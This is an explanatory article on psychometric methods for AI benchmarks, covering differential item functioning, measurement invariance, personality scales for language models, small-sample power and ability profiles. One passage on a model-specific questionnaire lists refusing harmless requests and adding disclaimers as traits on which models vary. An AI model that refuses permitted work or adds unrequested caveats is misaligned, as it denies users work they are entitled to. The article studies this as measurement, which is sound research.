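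Wallin and Huang illustrate the danger with five items. For the focal group, items 1 to 3 work normally, item 4 is 0.6 logits easier than it should be, and item 5 is 0.8 logits easier. The first row of the table shows these differences for two groups of equal ability. The second row shows what an analyst concludes after choosing item 5 as the anchor.

| | Items 1–3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Focal group's ability |
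|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | no DIF | 0.6 easier | 0.8 easier | equal |
| Item 5 as anchor | 0.8 harder | 0.2 harder | no DIF | 0.8 higher |

The analyst now blames three sound items and credits the focal group with an ability it doesn't have. Both rows predict exactly the same answers, so no amount of data can show which is right.

Purification is a trial-and-error search for good anchors. The analyst tests every item against the rest, drops the ones that show DIF from the matching score, recomputes the score, and repeats until the set stops changing. A badly chosen starting set can still lead the procedure to settle on the wrong items. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DIF Statistical Inference Without Knowing Anchoring Items*, add that several faulty items can make one another's DIF hard to detect or make sound items look faulty. They also object that the final p-values don't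 account for using the same data to choose the anchors. Using more anchors makes the link between the groups more precise, but raises the chance of including a bad one.

Another approach assumes that most items have no DIF but doesn't require knowing which ones. Among explanations that fit the data equally well, the analyst chooses the one with the smallest total absolute DIF. In the Rasch model, this means setting the median item's DIF to zero. The median of 0, 0, 0, 0.6 and 0.8 is 0, so the method recovers the true state in the table. A related technique, the lasso, penalizes nonzero DIF estimates while fitting the model. This shrinks small estimates to exactly zero, and the corresponding items become the anchors. Chen and colleagues use the smallest-total principle to obtain valid p-values and confidence intervals for each item without known anchors.

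The assumption can fail. If items 1 and 2 were sound and the other three were each 0.6 logits easier for the focal group, the median would be 0.6. The method would then classify items 3 to 5 as sound and items 1 and 2 as too hard, and it would overestimate the group's ability by 0.6 logits. This is a realistic danger for language models. If a developer's training data contained most of a benchmark's answers, most items would become easier for that developer's models, and a method that relies on the majority of items being sound would attribute the higher scores to ability.

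An analyst can compare items in pairs without an anchor. In both rows of the table, item 4 is 0.6 logits easier relative to item 1 for the focal group than for the reference group. The comparison does not show which of the two items causes the difference.

### From single items to the whole scale

Questionnaires and longer tests often have several subscales, and there the first question is whether the items group together in the same way for everyone. Multiple-group factor analysis addresses this. For each item it uses an equation such as

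X = α + λξ + ε,

where ξ is the trait, called a factor, λ is the item's loading on it, α is the intercept (the average answer when the trait is zero), and ε is a residual, the part of the answer that the trait doesn't explain. The analyst makes more and more of this equation equal across the groups and checks at each step whether the model still fits.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What one may then compare |
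|---|---|---|
| Configural | which items load on which factors | the general structure |
| Metric, or weak | also the loadings | how the trait relates to other variables |
| Scalar, or strong | also the intercepts | average levels of the trait |
| Strict | also the spread of the residuals | the observed scores themselves |

Each step removes one way that comparing scores can mislead. If an item's loading is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, the same rise in the trait moves the answer twice as far in the first group. If the loadings match but one group answers half a point higher at every level of the trait, its average will be higher even when the groups have the same trait levels. Equal intercepts rule that out, but the residuals can still vary more in one group, as with the two groups of models that both averaged 70% but cleared an 80% bar at different rates. This is why Meredith insisted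 on strict invariance where fairness is at stake. Wu, Li and Zumbo also treat it as necessary for comparing a trait across countries.

For pass-or-fail items, a loading corresponds to discrimination and an intercept to difficulty, so a failure of metric invariance appears as non-uniform DIF and a failure of scalar invariance as uniform DIF. In *Confirmatory Factor Analysis and Item Response Theory*, Reise, Widaman and Pugh (1993) applied both methods to the same mood ratings from Minnesota and China.

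Researchers judge whether a model fits partly by convention. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated. Its maximum is 1, and researchers usually want at least 0.90 or 0.95. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit relative to the model's complexity and should be below about 0.08, or 0.06 by a stricter standard. To compare two levels, the analyst checks how much the chi-square statistic, a measure of total misfit, rises relative to the number of restrictions added. With six items on one factor and two groups, equal loadings add five restrictions, and a total rise of more than 11.1 is significant at the 5% level. In large samples even trivial differences are significant, so many researchers also accept a restriction if it lowers the CFI by no more than 0.01.

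Full invariance is rare, so analysts often use weaker versions. Under partial invariance, the analyst lets the loadings or intercepts that violate invariance differ across groups and keeps the rest equal, so the remaining items act as anchors. The modification index helps find these violations by estimating how much the fit would improve if one restriction were lifted. Cheung (2025) lists the modification index among the common methods, along with alignment, which suits comparisons of many groups. Alignment looks for the scale on which the differences form the simplest pattern, without requiring any item to be exactly equal. Bayesian approximate invariance assumes in advance that all the differences are probably small but not zero. Wallin and Huang caution that these approaches rest on different assumptions, and they recommend openly reporting when reasonable choices lead to different conclusions.

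### Students and chatbots on the same exams

Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*, used the item-level tests to compare people with AI. They had answers from 931 students to a 22-item high school chemistry test and from more than 4,800 people to the 40-item quantitative section of a university entrance exam. They gave each test 20 times to each of six chatbots, an older and a newer model from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and treated the 120 runs of each test as 120 test-takers. The students were the reference group and the chatbots were the focal group.

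Averaged over the chemistry items, the students scored 71% and the chatbots 76%. The similar totals conceal very different results on particular items.

| Chemistry item | Students | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| 17: conservation of mass | 48% | 98% |
| 19: oxidation and reduction | 37% | 80% |
| 6: interpreting a diagram of particles | 92% | 48% |
| 15: comparing gas volumes | 78% | 37% |

The researchers matched test-takers on the rest score, removed people whose scores fell outside the chatbots' range, and ran the Mantel-Haenszel and logistic regression tests. Mantel-Haenszel flagged 17 of the 22 chemistry items and 29 of the 40 entrance-exam items. Logistic regression, which required R² to rise by at least 0.035, flagged 10 items in each set. Half of those 20 items had non-uniform DIF.

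To find out how often the methods wrongly flag items, the researchers replaced the chatbots with random samples of people and repeated the analysis 50 times. Logistic regression never flagged an entrance-exam item in these runs. In chemistry it flagged three items at least eight times each, all of which had almost no correlation with the rest of the test. The researchers therefore recommend logistic regression, but only for items that correlate at least 0.20 with the score on the rest of the test. They judged Mantel-Haenszel too noisy because it flagged many items once or twice and a few up to five times.

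The placebo results are kinder to Mantel-Haenszel than this verdict suggests. Its false alarms amount to about 3% of all the placebo tests, which is less than a 5% significance level permits. The logistic method looked cleaner partly because of its cut-off of 0.035, which according to Cichrová and colleagues classifies much real DIF as negligible. (The match is not exact, because they studied a different version of R².)

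The two methods also gave opposite directions on all 20 items that both flagged. When the logistic analysis showed an advantage for chatbots, Mantel-Haenszel showed one for people, and vice versa. Such complete disagreement more likely comes from reversed labels in one analysis than from the conflict between methods that the researchers inferred. The raw chemistry scores agree with the logistic results on all ten items.

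A more serious weakness is that the tests treat 20 runs of one chatbot as 20 independent test-takers, even though the runs tend to repeat the same answers. The chatbot group therefore holds much less information than its size implies, and the test results are less certain than they appear. The placebo runs could not reveal this problem because they replaced the chatbots with people who were independent of one another. The chatbot group also combined older models, which clustered at low scores, with newer ones, which clustered at high scores.

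Two chemistry experts then studied the flagged chemistry items. In their view, the chatbots did well where a formal rule settles the question and students often hold a misconception, such as the belief that table salt consists of atoms instead of ions. The chatbots did worse on diagrams, questions that turn on a subtle point of wording, and long calculations. The explanation about long calculations is doubtful, because item 16 also requires a sequence of steps and the chatbots scored 92% on it, compared with 43% for the students. The experts knew in advance which group each item favored, and they didn't check whether unflagged items had the same features.

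The trouble with diagrams is more plausible, and it shows how hard DIF can be to interpret. If reading diagrams is a separate ability that chatbots have less of, items 6 and 7 may be sound chemistry items, and the DIF may come from matching on one total score. Zeinfeld and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and also note that the newer models may have seen some questions in training. The cause of the DIF matters a great deal to anyone who wants to claim that chatbots know as much chemistry as students, though hardly to a teacher who wants to know which questions a chatbot can answer for a student.

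### Personality scales

Comparing chatbots with people fails at an earlier stage when the test is a personality questionnaire. Personality questionnaires usually measure the Big Five traits, such as extraversion and open-mindedness, by asking people how much they agree with statements about themselves. Many researchers have given these questionnaires to language models and reported that the resulting profiles look human.

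Sühr and colleagues explain that a human-looking average is weak evidence because a model can produce one without responding to the content of the statements. In one reference sample, people's averages on the five traits lay between 2.89 and 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a model answers "agree a little", worth 4 points, to every statement. For about half the statements, agreement counts against the trait, so the scoring turns those 4s into 2s. The model then averages about 3 on all five traits, much like a typical person.

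The factor structure is harder to match by accident. Sühr and colleagues gave GPT-4 a 60-item Big Five questionnaire 100 times and compared the factor loadings with those from 470 people. One statement describes a person who is inventive and finds clever ways to do things. In people's answers, it loaded 0.60 on open-mindedness and low on the other traits. In GPT-4's, it loaded 0.25 on open-mindedness and 0.24 on neuroticism. Open-mindedness accounted for about 36% of the variation in people's answers to the statement and about 6% in GPT-4's.

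This comparison is flawed because the human loadings come from differences among 470 people, whereas the GPT-4 loadings come from random variation among runs of a single model. Eighteen of the 60 statements had to be left out because GPT-4 always gave the same answer. Low loadings are expected when there is little real variation to explain, so they may be due more to treating one model as a population than to the questionnaire. Sühr and colleagues accept that this choice is disputable, but they had also found no invariance when they created variation in other ways, such as by telling a model to answer as different characters. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023) reports that the loadings from models' answers differ substantially from human ones.

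Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, summarizes earlier studies with similar results. Language models tended to agree with statements regardless of content, the items did not form five blocks, and the five-factor model fitted poorly even where Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistent a scale's items are with one another, was high. This is a failure of configural invariance, which must hold before equal loadings or intercepts can be tested. A statement such as "this model is more extraverted than the average person" therefore has no clear meaning.

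One remedy is to design a questionnaire for models from the start. Contreras wrote 300 items about behavior on which language models are known to vary, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers, and put each item 30 times to 25 models from 17 developers. He weighted the data so that each model counted once, because repeated runs of a model are not independent test-takers. The answers yielded five factors, including guardedness and verbosity, and these five bore little resemblance to the Big Five personality traits.

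This structure was fairly stable across developers. Contreras left out each developer's models in turn, and at least 90% of the items stayed with their original factor every time. Verbosity was the exception, as its loadings changed a good deal without OpenAI's four models. Results on the usual fit criteria were mixed. The RMSEA was 0.072, within the looser limit, but the CFI was only 0.646. Contreras relied instead on the repeated appearance of the same factors.

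He then checked the scores against behavior. The models answered 20 ordinary user requests, and 151 people rated a sample of the answers for the same five traits. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. For guardedness, the trait with the most reliable ratings, it was −0.14. Llama 4 Maverick, for example, described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but the raters placed it almost two standard deviations above the average.

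## Objections to requiring invariance

Hardly any test meets the standard of full invariance, which Robitzsch and Lüdtke (2023) liken to a unicorn in *Why full, partial, or approximate measurement invariance are not a prerequisite*. If comparisons without it are meaningless, then so are most published comparisons between countries, and presumably most leaderboards. Some psychometricians conclude that the requirement is wrong. Another objection is that invariance tests suit samples of thousands of unrelated people, while an AI study may have ten closely related models in each group.

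### Dropping items can change the question

Under invariance, groups perform differently only because they differ in ability, so once the scale is set, every item gives the same estimate of the gap in ability. Without invariance, the estimate varies from item to item. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue that an average gap still exists, just as a drug has an average effect even if it helps some patients more than others. They say that statistics cannot settle how much each item should count toward that average, so someone has to decide.

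Suppose a chemistry benchmark has 80 items in plain text and 20 that require reading a diagram, and two developers' models score as follows.

| | 80 text items | 20 diagram items | All 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer R | 75% | 70% | 74% |
| Developer F | 75% | 40% | 68% |

An analyst who uses the text items as anchors will flag the diagram items, and dropping them reduces the gap from six points to zero. But chemists read diagrams all the time, so for a laboratory choosing an assistant the six-point gap is real, and the shorter test doesn't measure what the laboratory needs to know. If the evaluator's software sent blurred images to F's models, zero is the better estimate. The answer sheets are identical in both cases, so Robitzsch and Lüdtke want a reason from outside the statistics before anyone removes an item.

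Critics of requiring invariance also object to partial invariance, in which the analyst lets some items differ between groups. Each pair of groups may then be compared on different items, so Poland and Germany are compared on one set of questions and Poland and Austria on another. These critics prefer to keep every item, weight all items equally, and fit a model with equal item parameters, even though they know it isn't exactly true. They can then include the variation across items in the margin of error. If the gap between two developers varies across items with a standard deviation of 0.6 logits, the average gap over 40 items has a standard error of 0.6 / √40, or about 0.095 logits, from this source alone. An average gap of 0.3 logits would still be distinguishable from zero, but a gap of 0.1 would not.

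The political scientist Christian Welzel and his colleagues reached a similar view from international surveys of values, and called non-invariance an overstated problem. They argued that much of it arises from arithmetic. When nearly everyone in a country picks the top of a five-point scale, answers barely vary, so the items correlate weakly and the loadings differ from those in other countries, even if people everywhere understand the questions the same way. They preferred to check whether national averages relate to other facts about a country as theory predicts. The agreement between the Rosetta Stone capability scale and METR's time horizons is evidence of this kind for AI.

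Bart Meuleman and colleagues replied that statistical models for ordered categories already deal with the ends of a scale. They also thought the outside check was circular, because a correlation across countries can be taken at face value only if the averages are already comparable. They argued that a comparison should reflect "true differences rather than measurement differences". Robitzsch and Lüdtke answered that nobody observes the true differences, so an analyst has to infer them from the same answers.

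The psychologists David Funder and Gwendolyn Gardiner have more practical misgivings. Large international studies almost never meet the standard of invariance, so requiring it can discourage people from comparing cultures at all.

These critics have a good case against a flat ban on comparing groups, but their case is weaker for AI benchmarks than for many questionnaires. Robitzsch and Lüdtke argue, in part, that researchers often use a fixed scale, so it doesn't matter whether different items would have changed the result. But people who cite MMLU want to measure an ability that extends beyond its questions. If one developer's models had memorized 20 of the answers, an average over all the items would count the memorization as knowledge, and it would be hard to defend those 20 items as part of the domain.

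The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Robitzsch and Lüdtke still recommend invariance tests for finding suspicious items, and they expect translators to produce equivalent questions. Sühr and colleagues call invariance necessary, but they criticize only people who treat benchmark scores as measurements, and they accept that a plain ranking of models is useful for research. So a benchmark with uneven items can show that R's models did better on these 100 items, but an evaluator who claims that they are better at chemistry has to explain why the uneven items belong in the test.

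### Tests built for thousands of people

Even an evaluator who wants to test for invariance may lack the data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, note that benchmarks usually have fewer test-takers and far more items than human tests do. They simulated answers in 18,000 conditions under three IRT models, using item parameters and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks. They then checked how well four estimation methods recovered the true values they had set.

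Two of the methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo, are long established. The other two, variational inference and a neural network, are newer to this field and appeal to evaluators with large benchmarks, where the classical methods could become infeasible. The methods that did scale could give unreliable estimates of item properties, and even unreliable rankings, when there were few models or their abilities were far from normally distributed. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, cites the study as evidence that 30 test-takers are too few to recover item parameters well.

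*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) reports fitting the two-parameter model to only 15 language models, whereas the usual advice for human tests is at least 200 people. The fit did not converge. Its ability estimates ran from −15.9 to 11.1 and its difficulty estimates from −31.9 to 25.2, which is implausibly wide given that a difference of two logits is enough to raise the chance of success from 50% to 88%. Yet the ranking of the language models barely changed (a correlation of 0.986), and under the one-parameter model it stayed exactly the same.

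The objection therefore applies most to claims about items, including claims of differential item functioning (DIF). Simple methods may be enough for ranking models. Bulut fitted both the Rasch and the two-parameter model to 166 runs of AI coding agents, and the two sets of ability estimates correlated at 0.995.

### Ten models in a group

Low power is the most serious difficulty, because it makes a bad test look good. Suppose each group has ten models, all equally able, and an item has differential item functioning (DIF) at the lower limit of what ETS calls large. On average, 50% of the reference group's models pass the item and 35% of the focal group's do. At the 5% level, an item of middling difficulty usually needs a gap of five models to be significant, such as seven passes against two. With these pass rates, the result is significant about 9% of the time.

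An analyst therefore learns almost nothing when the test does not flag an item. Suppose the analyst initially gave the item a 20% chance of having differential item functioning (DIF) of this size. Bayes' rule gives the updated chance after the test fails to flag it.

| Models in each group | Chance of flagging the item if it has DIF | Chance that it has DIF after no flag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9% | 19% |
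| 50 | 33% | 15% |
| 170 | 80% | 5% |

The problem is worse for a whole benchmark. If 20 of 100 items have DIF of this size and each group has ten models, an analyst who doesn't correct for multiple testing should expect to flag about two of the faulty items and three or four of the sound ones. With the simplest correction, an item is flagged only if the groups differ by about eight models out of ten, so the analyst will report "no DIF detected" about 94% of the time, even though a fifth of the items are faulty. Detecting a given faulty item 80% of the time after this correction would take about 400 models per group.

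The test overestimates the gaps it does flag. If only observed gaps of 40 or 50 percentage points can reach significance, an item with a true gap of 15 points will appear to have a gap about three times as large whenever the test flags it.

The same problem affects links between whole benchmarks. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, on a log-odds scale. The slope was 0.976, close to the value of 1 that would mean a step on one test matches a step of the same size on the other. But the plausible range was 0.79 to 1.16, and the design could reliably detect only departures from 1 of about 25% or more. Detecting a 10% departure would take roughly 23 models, or 31 for the link between the two versions of METR's test.

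Small groups can still reveal large differences. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic and flagged 13 HarmBench items under their strict cut-off. They flagged none when they compared closed models with open-weight ones, although the closed models averaged 0.776 and the open-weight models 0.507. The gap doesn't contradict that result, because it may reflect only a difference in ability. But groups so far apart probably have few members of equal ability, and a DIF test compares only those members.

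### Related models and uninformative items

The calculation above generously assumed that the ten models in each group were independent. Many models are fine-tuned versions of the same base model and tend to miss the same items. Paquin and Jain found that their 1,000 MMLU models had 869 distinct sets of weights and only 50 combinations of base family and size.

Models built from the same base model provide less evidence than the same number of independent models. If n models come in families of m, and two models in a family give answers to an item that correlate at ρ after controlling for ability, the sample is equivalent to about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent models. Ten models built from two base models, five from each, with ρ = 0.5, are equivalent to 10 / 3, or about three. Shared ancestry also produces false alarms. If one base model memorized an answer, all five models built from it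 pass that item, and the test treats a gap of five as significant.

Paquin and Jain regard the redundancy among models as harmless for their item parameters. When they randomly split the 1,000 models into halves and fitted each half separately, the two sets of item difficulties correlated at 0.992. That correlation is impressive, but a random split puts related models in both halves. The result shows that the difficulties are stable for this pool of models, but it is much weaker evidence about a model family outside the pool.

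The shape of the ability distribution matters because many fitting methods assume a bell curve, whereas models often form two clusters, one small and weak and the other large and strong, with little in between. Suppose ten models have an ability of −2 and ten have an ability of 2. If an item's difficulty rises from −0.5 to 0.5, its expected number of passes falls from 11 to 9, a change that chance could easily hide. With all 20 models at an ability of 0, it would fall from about 12 to 8. In ordinary test data, assuming a bell curve often does little harm. *How Common Are Estimated Latent-Distribution Departures From Normality?* (2026) compared fits with and without the assumption on 496 data sets. The median change in reliability, the share of the spread in estimated abilities that is real and not noise, was between 0.005 and 0.025, depending on the measure, though in some cases it reached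 0.27. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that the assumption is more of a concern with small sets of AI models.

Items that every model passes carry no information about differences between models, so analysts drop them. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, removed 1,685 of 20,986 items because every generative model in their sample gave the same answer. Most of these were items that all the models got right, and a large share came from safety tests. Dropping such items is reasonable for fitting curves but awkward for safety. If one developer's models handle a dangerous request properly 99% of the time and another's do so 97% of the time, the second developer's models fail three times as often. The difference is 1.1 on the logit scale, well within the range classed as large. Yet with ten models from each developer and one attempt per model, there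 is a two-in-three chance that all 20 pass and the item is dropped.

Anchors are also hard to validate. Purification works poorly with a test that catches 9% of the faulty items, because the other 91% stay in the matching score. Sometimes the comparison group doesn't exist. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which builds a quality-adjusted price index for AI services, uses ten benchmarks as anchors for capability. Its main check compared models released before and after each benchmark, but seven of the ten had no usable group of earlier models. A second check, which grouped models by calendar year, could test nine anchors and flagged six. Methods that find anchors by assuming that most items are sound would be unreliable in this case.

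### What small studies can do

A common remedy for sparse data is a prior, a statement of which parameter values are plausible before seeing any answers. It pulls extreme estimates back toward plausible values. With 1,000 models per item, Paquin and Jain could say that the data outweighed the prior. With 15, the prior strongly influences the estimates, and it has to cover every parameter. The failed two-parameter fit already included a penalty that kept discriminations near 1, but the fitting program made the abilities and difficulties enormous instead.

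A prior can also determine the result when data are sparse. Bulut estimated how much of a coding agent's ability comes from the language model and how much from the scaffold, the program that gives the model its tools and instructions. Over all 166 runs, scaffolds seemed to account for 38% of the variation. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so for most runs the split between model and scaffold depended on the prior rather than the data. Among the 35 runs in which models and scaffolds overlapped, the scaffolds' share was 14%, with a plausible range of 2% to 39%. Similarly, a prior that puts most of its weight on small DIF will make a benchmark with few test-takers look invariant.

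Simulation is safer and takes little effort. Cut-offs set on simulated data without differential item functioning (DIF), like those of Stewart and colleagues, guard against false alarms. They protect less well if the simulated models are independent but the real ones are related, so the simulation should copy the family structure. The analyst should also simulate data with DIF of a known size and report how often the test finds it. Otherwise, when a test finds no DIF, readers can't tell whether the benchmark is free of it or the test is too weak to detect it. Jiang and colleagues advise simulating from one's own fitted model. Bulut did this for leaderboards of 15 models and 6 scaffolds. The estimated task difficulties correlated at 0.96 with the true ones, but the 95% intervals for the ability of untried model-scaffold pairings contained the true value only 82% to 92% of the time.

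Dividing the data by developer deals with ancestry more directly. An analyst can leave out each developer's models in turn, as Contreras did, and check whether the items still behave the same way. A random split would probably miss an item whose difficulty holds only while one company's models are in the pool. Land and Bikel instead limited the similarity between models by choosing 114 so that no two had patterns of right and wrong answers correlating at 0.8 or more. That removes near-copies, though the highest remaining correlation was still 0.78.

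Getting more information from each model also helps. Some models expose the probability they assign to each answer option, and a 55% probability on the right answer is more informative than a pass alone. In simulations, Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, found that adding test-takers with these probabilities improved the item estimates more efficiently than adding test-takers with only passes and fails. But many models don't expose these probabilities, and those that reason at length before answering may not have a comparable figure.

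An analyst who suspects a specific set of items can test them together. If the two groups' success rates are 50% and 35% on each of 20 diagram items, a test with ten models per group would detect the difference in the set's average about 86% of the time, compared with 9% for a single item. The analyst must choose the set before looking at the results, the DIF must favor the same group on every item, and the models' answers to different items must be independent at equal ability.

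Outsiders who see only averages can do none of this. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should publish each item, the test conditions, and each model's response and result. Every benchmark run already produces these records, but evaluators usually discard them after computing the score. The paper introduces OpenEval, a public collection of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

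Researchers have already found faults by checking published records. Bulut compared the task-by-task files for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software repair tasks, with the accompanying scores. One run had a reported score of 69.6%, but its file marked every task as a failure. Land and Bikel looked for items on which stronger models were more likely to disagree with the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had a wrong label, judged against reference labels that came mostly from other AI models. Their method needs only a table of passes and fails, so benchmark maintainers can rerun it as new models appear.

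Publication won't by itself make the groups large enough. OpenEval has between 11 and 252 models per data set, and even 252 models split into two equal groups would leave only 126 in each, short of the 170 needed. Publishing items also lets them leak into training data, and for tests of dangerous knowledge the questions themselves may be hazardous. A developer could instead release a table of passes and fails that identifies items by number and omits their text. Outsiders could then test for DIF, but they would have to trust the developer to read the flagged items and explain them.

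## The case for reporting profiles

Advocates of profiles treat uneven competence as a finding to publish. They would rather show a model's results by subject or skill than adjust the test until a single number is safe to use. For example, a chemist choosing an assistant would want to know if one developer's models read diagrams badly, whatever a DIF test concludes about the diagram items. Profiles also avoid the worst problem of DIF tests, which is that they need a large group of comparable models. But a profile needs enough items in every subgroup, and someone has to decide what the subgroups are.

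In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women. Medical imaging researchers later found a similar problem, which they named hidden stratification. Programs that detected collapsed lungs on X-rays did much better on patients who had already been treated with a chest drain than on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. Nobody had labeled the drains, so the average hid the difference. Other researchers began to report worst-group accuracy, which is a program's accuracy on the group it handles worst. By that measure, models A and B, which tied at 70% overall in the first section, score 70% and 40%.

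### How evenly a score is spread

*The Flaw of Averages* describes its work as close in spirit to this literature, but it asks about the benchmark instead of the model, specifically whether the average represents performance across the benchmark's parts. Its measure, HARMONY, condenses a profile into a number between 0 and 1.

The team first has to find the parts, or subdomains. It compares the probabilities that a model assigns to possible answers on each pair of items, and counts two items as similar if the model's predictions for them are similar. A clustering program then sorts the items into between 2 and 20 groups, choosing the number that gives the most compact and distinct groups. Each model gets its own grouping. With s for the accuracy in a subdomain, w for its share of the items, μ for the overall average and k for the number of subdomains, the formulas are

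K = exp(−((s − μ) / b)²)

p = wK / Σ(wK)

HARMONY = −Σ p ln(p) / ln(k).

The first line gives each subdomain a weight that shrinks as its accuracy moves away from the average. The second combines that weight with the subdomain's size and rescales the results to add up to 1. The third is the entropy of those shares, which is highest when they are all equal. The bandwidth, b, sets how far from the average a subdomain can be before it counts for little. The team sets b to about 1.48 times the median distance of the subdomains' accuracies from their median, with a minimum of 2 percentage points.

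This choice has an odd effect, which shows up with four subdomains of equal size and an overall average of 65%.

| Accuracy in the four subdomains | Gap between best and worst | Bandwidth | HARMONY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 68%, 66%, 64%, 62% | 6 points | 3 points | 0.93 |
| 80%, 70%, 60%, 50% | 30 points | 15 points | 0.93 |
| 95%, 75%, 55%, 35% | 60 points | 30 points | 0.93 |

The bandwidth grows in proportion to the spread, so HARMONY measures the shape of the unevenness and not its size. This also happens with real models. Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, had nearly the same HARMONY on MMLU's college biology items (0.757) and college physics items (0.765). Its scores ranged from 72% to 89% across the three biology subdomains and from 12% to 100% across the seven physics subdomains.

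The team deliberately chose a measure of how performance is distributed over the subdomains, rather than variance, which measures how large the differences are. The team also objects that variance depends on the scale of the scores and has no fixed upper limit, which makes benchmarks hard to compare. Entropy converts into an effective number of subdomains near the average, which is about 3.6 out of 4 in all three rows of the table. These are fair reasons to use entropy when comparing benchmarks, but entropy doesn't help a buyer who needs to know whether a model's weakest area is at 62% or 35%.

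A low value doesn't always mean uneven competence either. If one subdomain holds 85% of the items and three others hold 5% each, a model that scores 65% in all four gets a HARMONY of 0.42. The team intends this, because one large subdomain dominates such a benchmark's average. But a reader who sees only the 0.42 can't tell whether the model's competence is uneven or the items are unevenly distributed across subdomains. The team recommends HARMONY as a complement to subdomain results.

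The team computed HARMONY for 36 open-weight models from five families on 19 multiple-choice benchmarks. It then rebalanced the benchmarks by removing items that were very similar to others, removing more from benchmarks with low HARMONY. The formula removes about 7% of items from a benchmark with a HARMONY of 0.9 and about 24% from one at 0.5. Accuracy on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, stayed fairly stable. Accuracy on PubMedQA, which asks about biomedical research, shifted substantially, and the shift was statistically significant for many models.

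Removing more items would by itself produce larger shifts, so the team repeated the experiment, removing the same fraction from every benchmark, at fractions from 10% to 50%, and found the same pattern. A PubMedQA score therefore depends a good deal on how many near-duplicates the benchmark contains. This is a problem for anyone who quotes the score as a measure of medical competence, though the experiment doesn't show that the rebalanced mix is closer to what doctors need.

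### Rating what each item demands

A label such as "physics" can show where a model fails but not why. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) instead rates what each item demands, using 18 scales that run from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover general abilities such as logical reasoning and attention, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how much work it combines, which make it harder without requiring more ability. A separate variable records how hard the answer is to guess.

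Two examples come from a 2025 preprint by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. In a psychological test, Sally leaves a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A puzzle about which of five overlapping categories contain one another might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding other minds.

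GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, applied the scales to 16,108 items from 20 benchmarks. Five people independently rated a sample, and their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 is perfect. GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus they later reached averaged 0.86. The ratings showed that none of the benchmarks both covered a wide range of levels on everything it was meant to measure and stayed low on everything else. For example, the items in MedCalcBench, a test of medical calculation, varied widely in how much attention and scanning they required but not in how much quantitative reasoning they required.

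To measure a model's ability on one scale, Zhou and colleagues keep, at each level, only the items whose demands on the other scales don't exceed that level. They plot the model's success rate against the level and fit a falling curve. The area under the curve is the ability, which roughly equals the level at which the model succeeds half the time. Repeating this for all 18 scales gives an ability profile. The calculation doesn't use other models' answers, so an evaluator can profile a single new model, whereas ordinary IRT needs results from many models.

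The profile can explain results that look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B's accuracy ranged from 13.3% to 90.5% on four benchmarks that supposedly test mathematical reasoning. Its profile shows abilities of 4.5 for quantitative reasoning and 4.3 for logical reasoning.

| Benchmark | Accuracy | What the items demand |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 90.5% | typically 2 for quantitative and 1 for logical reasoning |
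| OlymMATH Easy | 61.8% | more reasoning than GPQA |
| GPQA | 59.1% | less reasoning than OlymMATH Easy, but much more scientific knowledge |
| OlymMATH Hard | 13.3% | reasoning at around level 4, sometimes 5 |

The profile suggests a good reasoner that lacks some scientific knowledge and is near its limit on olympiad problems, whereas the average of the four scores would have suggested a mediocre one. The profile doesn't fully separate the abilities, though. An item at level 4 for logic may also be at level 4 for attention, so a weakness in attention can lower the estimate for logic.

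Zhou and colleagues also used the ratings to predict which items a model would pass. For each of 15 models, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to estimate the probability of success from an item's ratings. They judged the predictions by AUROC and calibration error. AUROC is the chance that an item the model passed received a higher prediction than an item it failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted and actual success rates.

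| Items predicted | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| New items from tasks used in training | 0.84 | 1 percentage point |
| Items from new tasks | 0.81 | 2 points |
| Items from new benchmarks | 0.75 | 4 points |

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a LLaMA model to predict success from the text of the question. It did about as well as the ratings on familiar tasks, but its calibration error was 4 points. Its AUROC on new tasks was 0.79, slightly below the ratings' 0.81, but fell much further on new benchmarks. The ratings' main advantages are therefore good calibration and a smaller drop in performance on unfamiliar material. They are also readable, so an evaluator can see which demand led to a low prediction.

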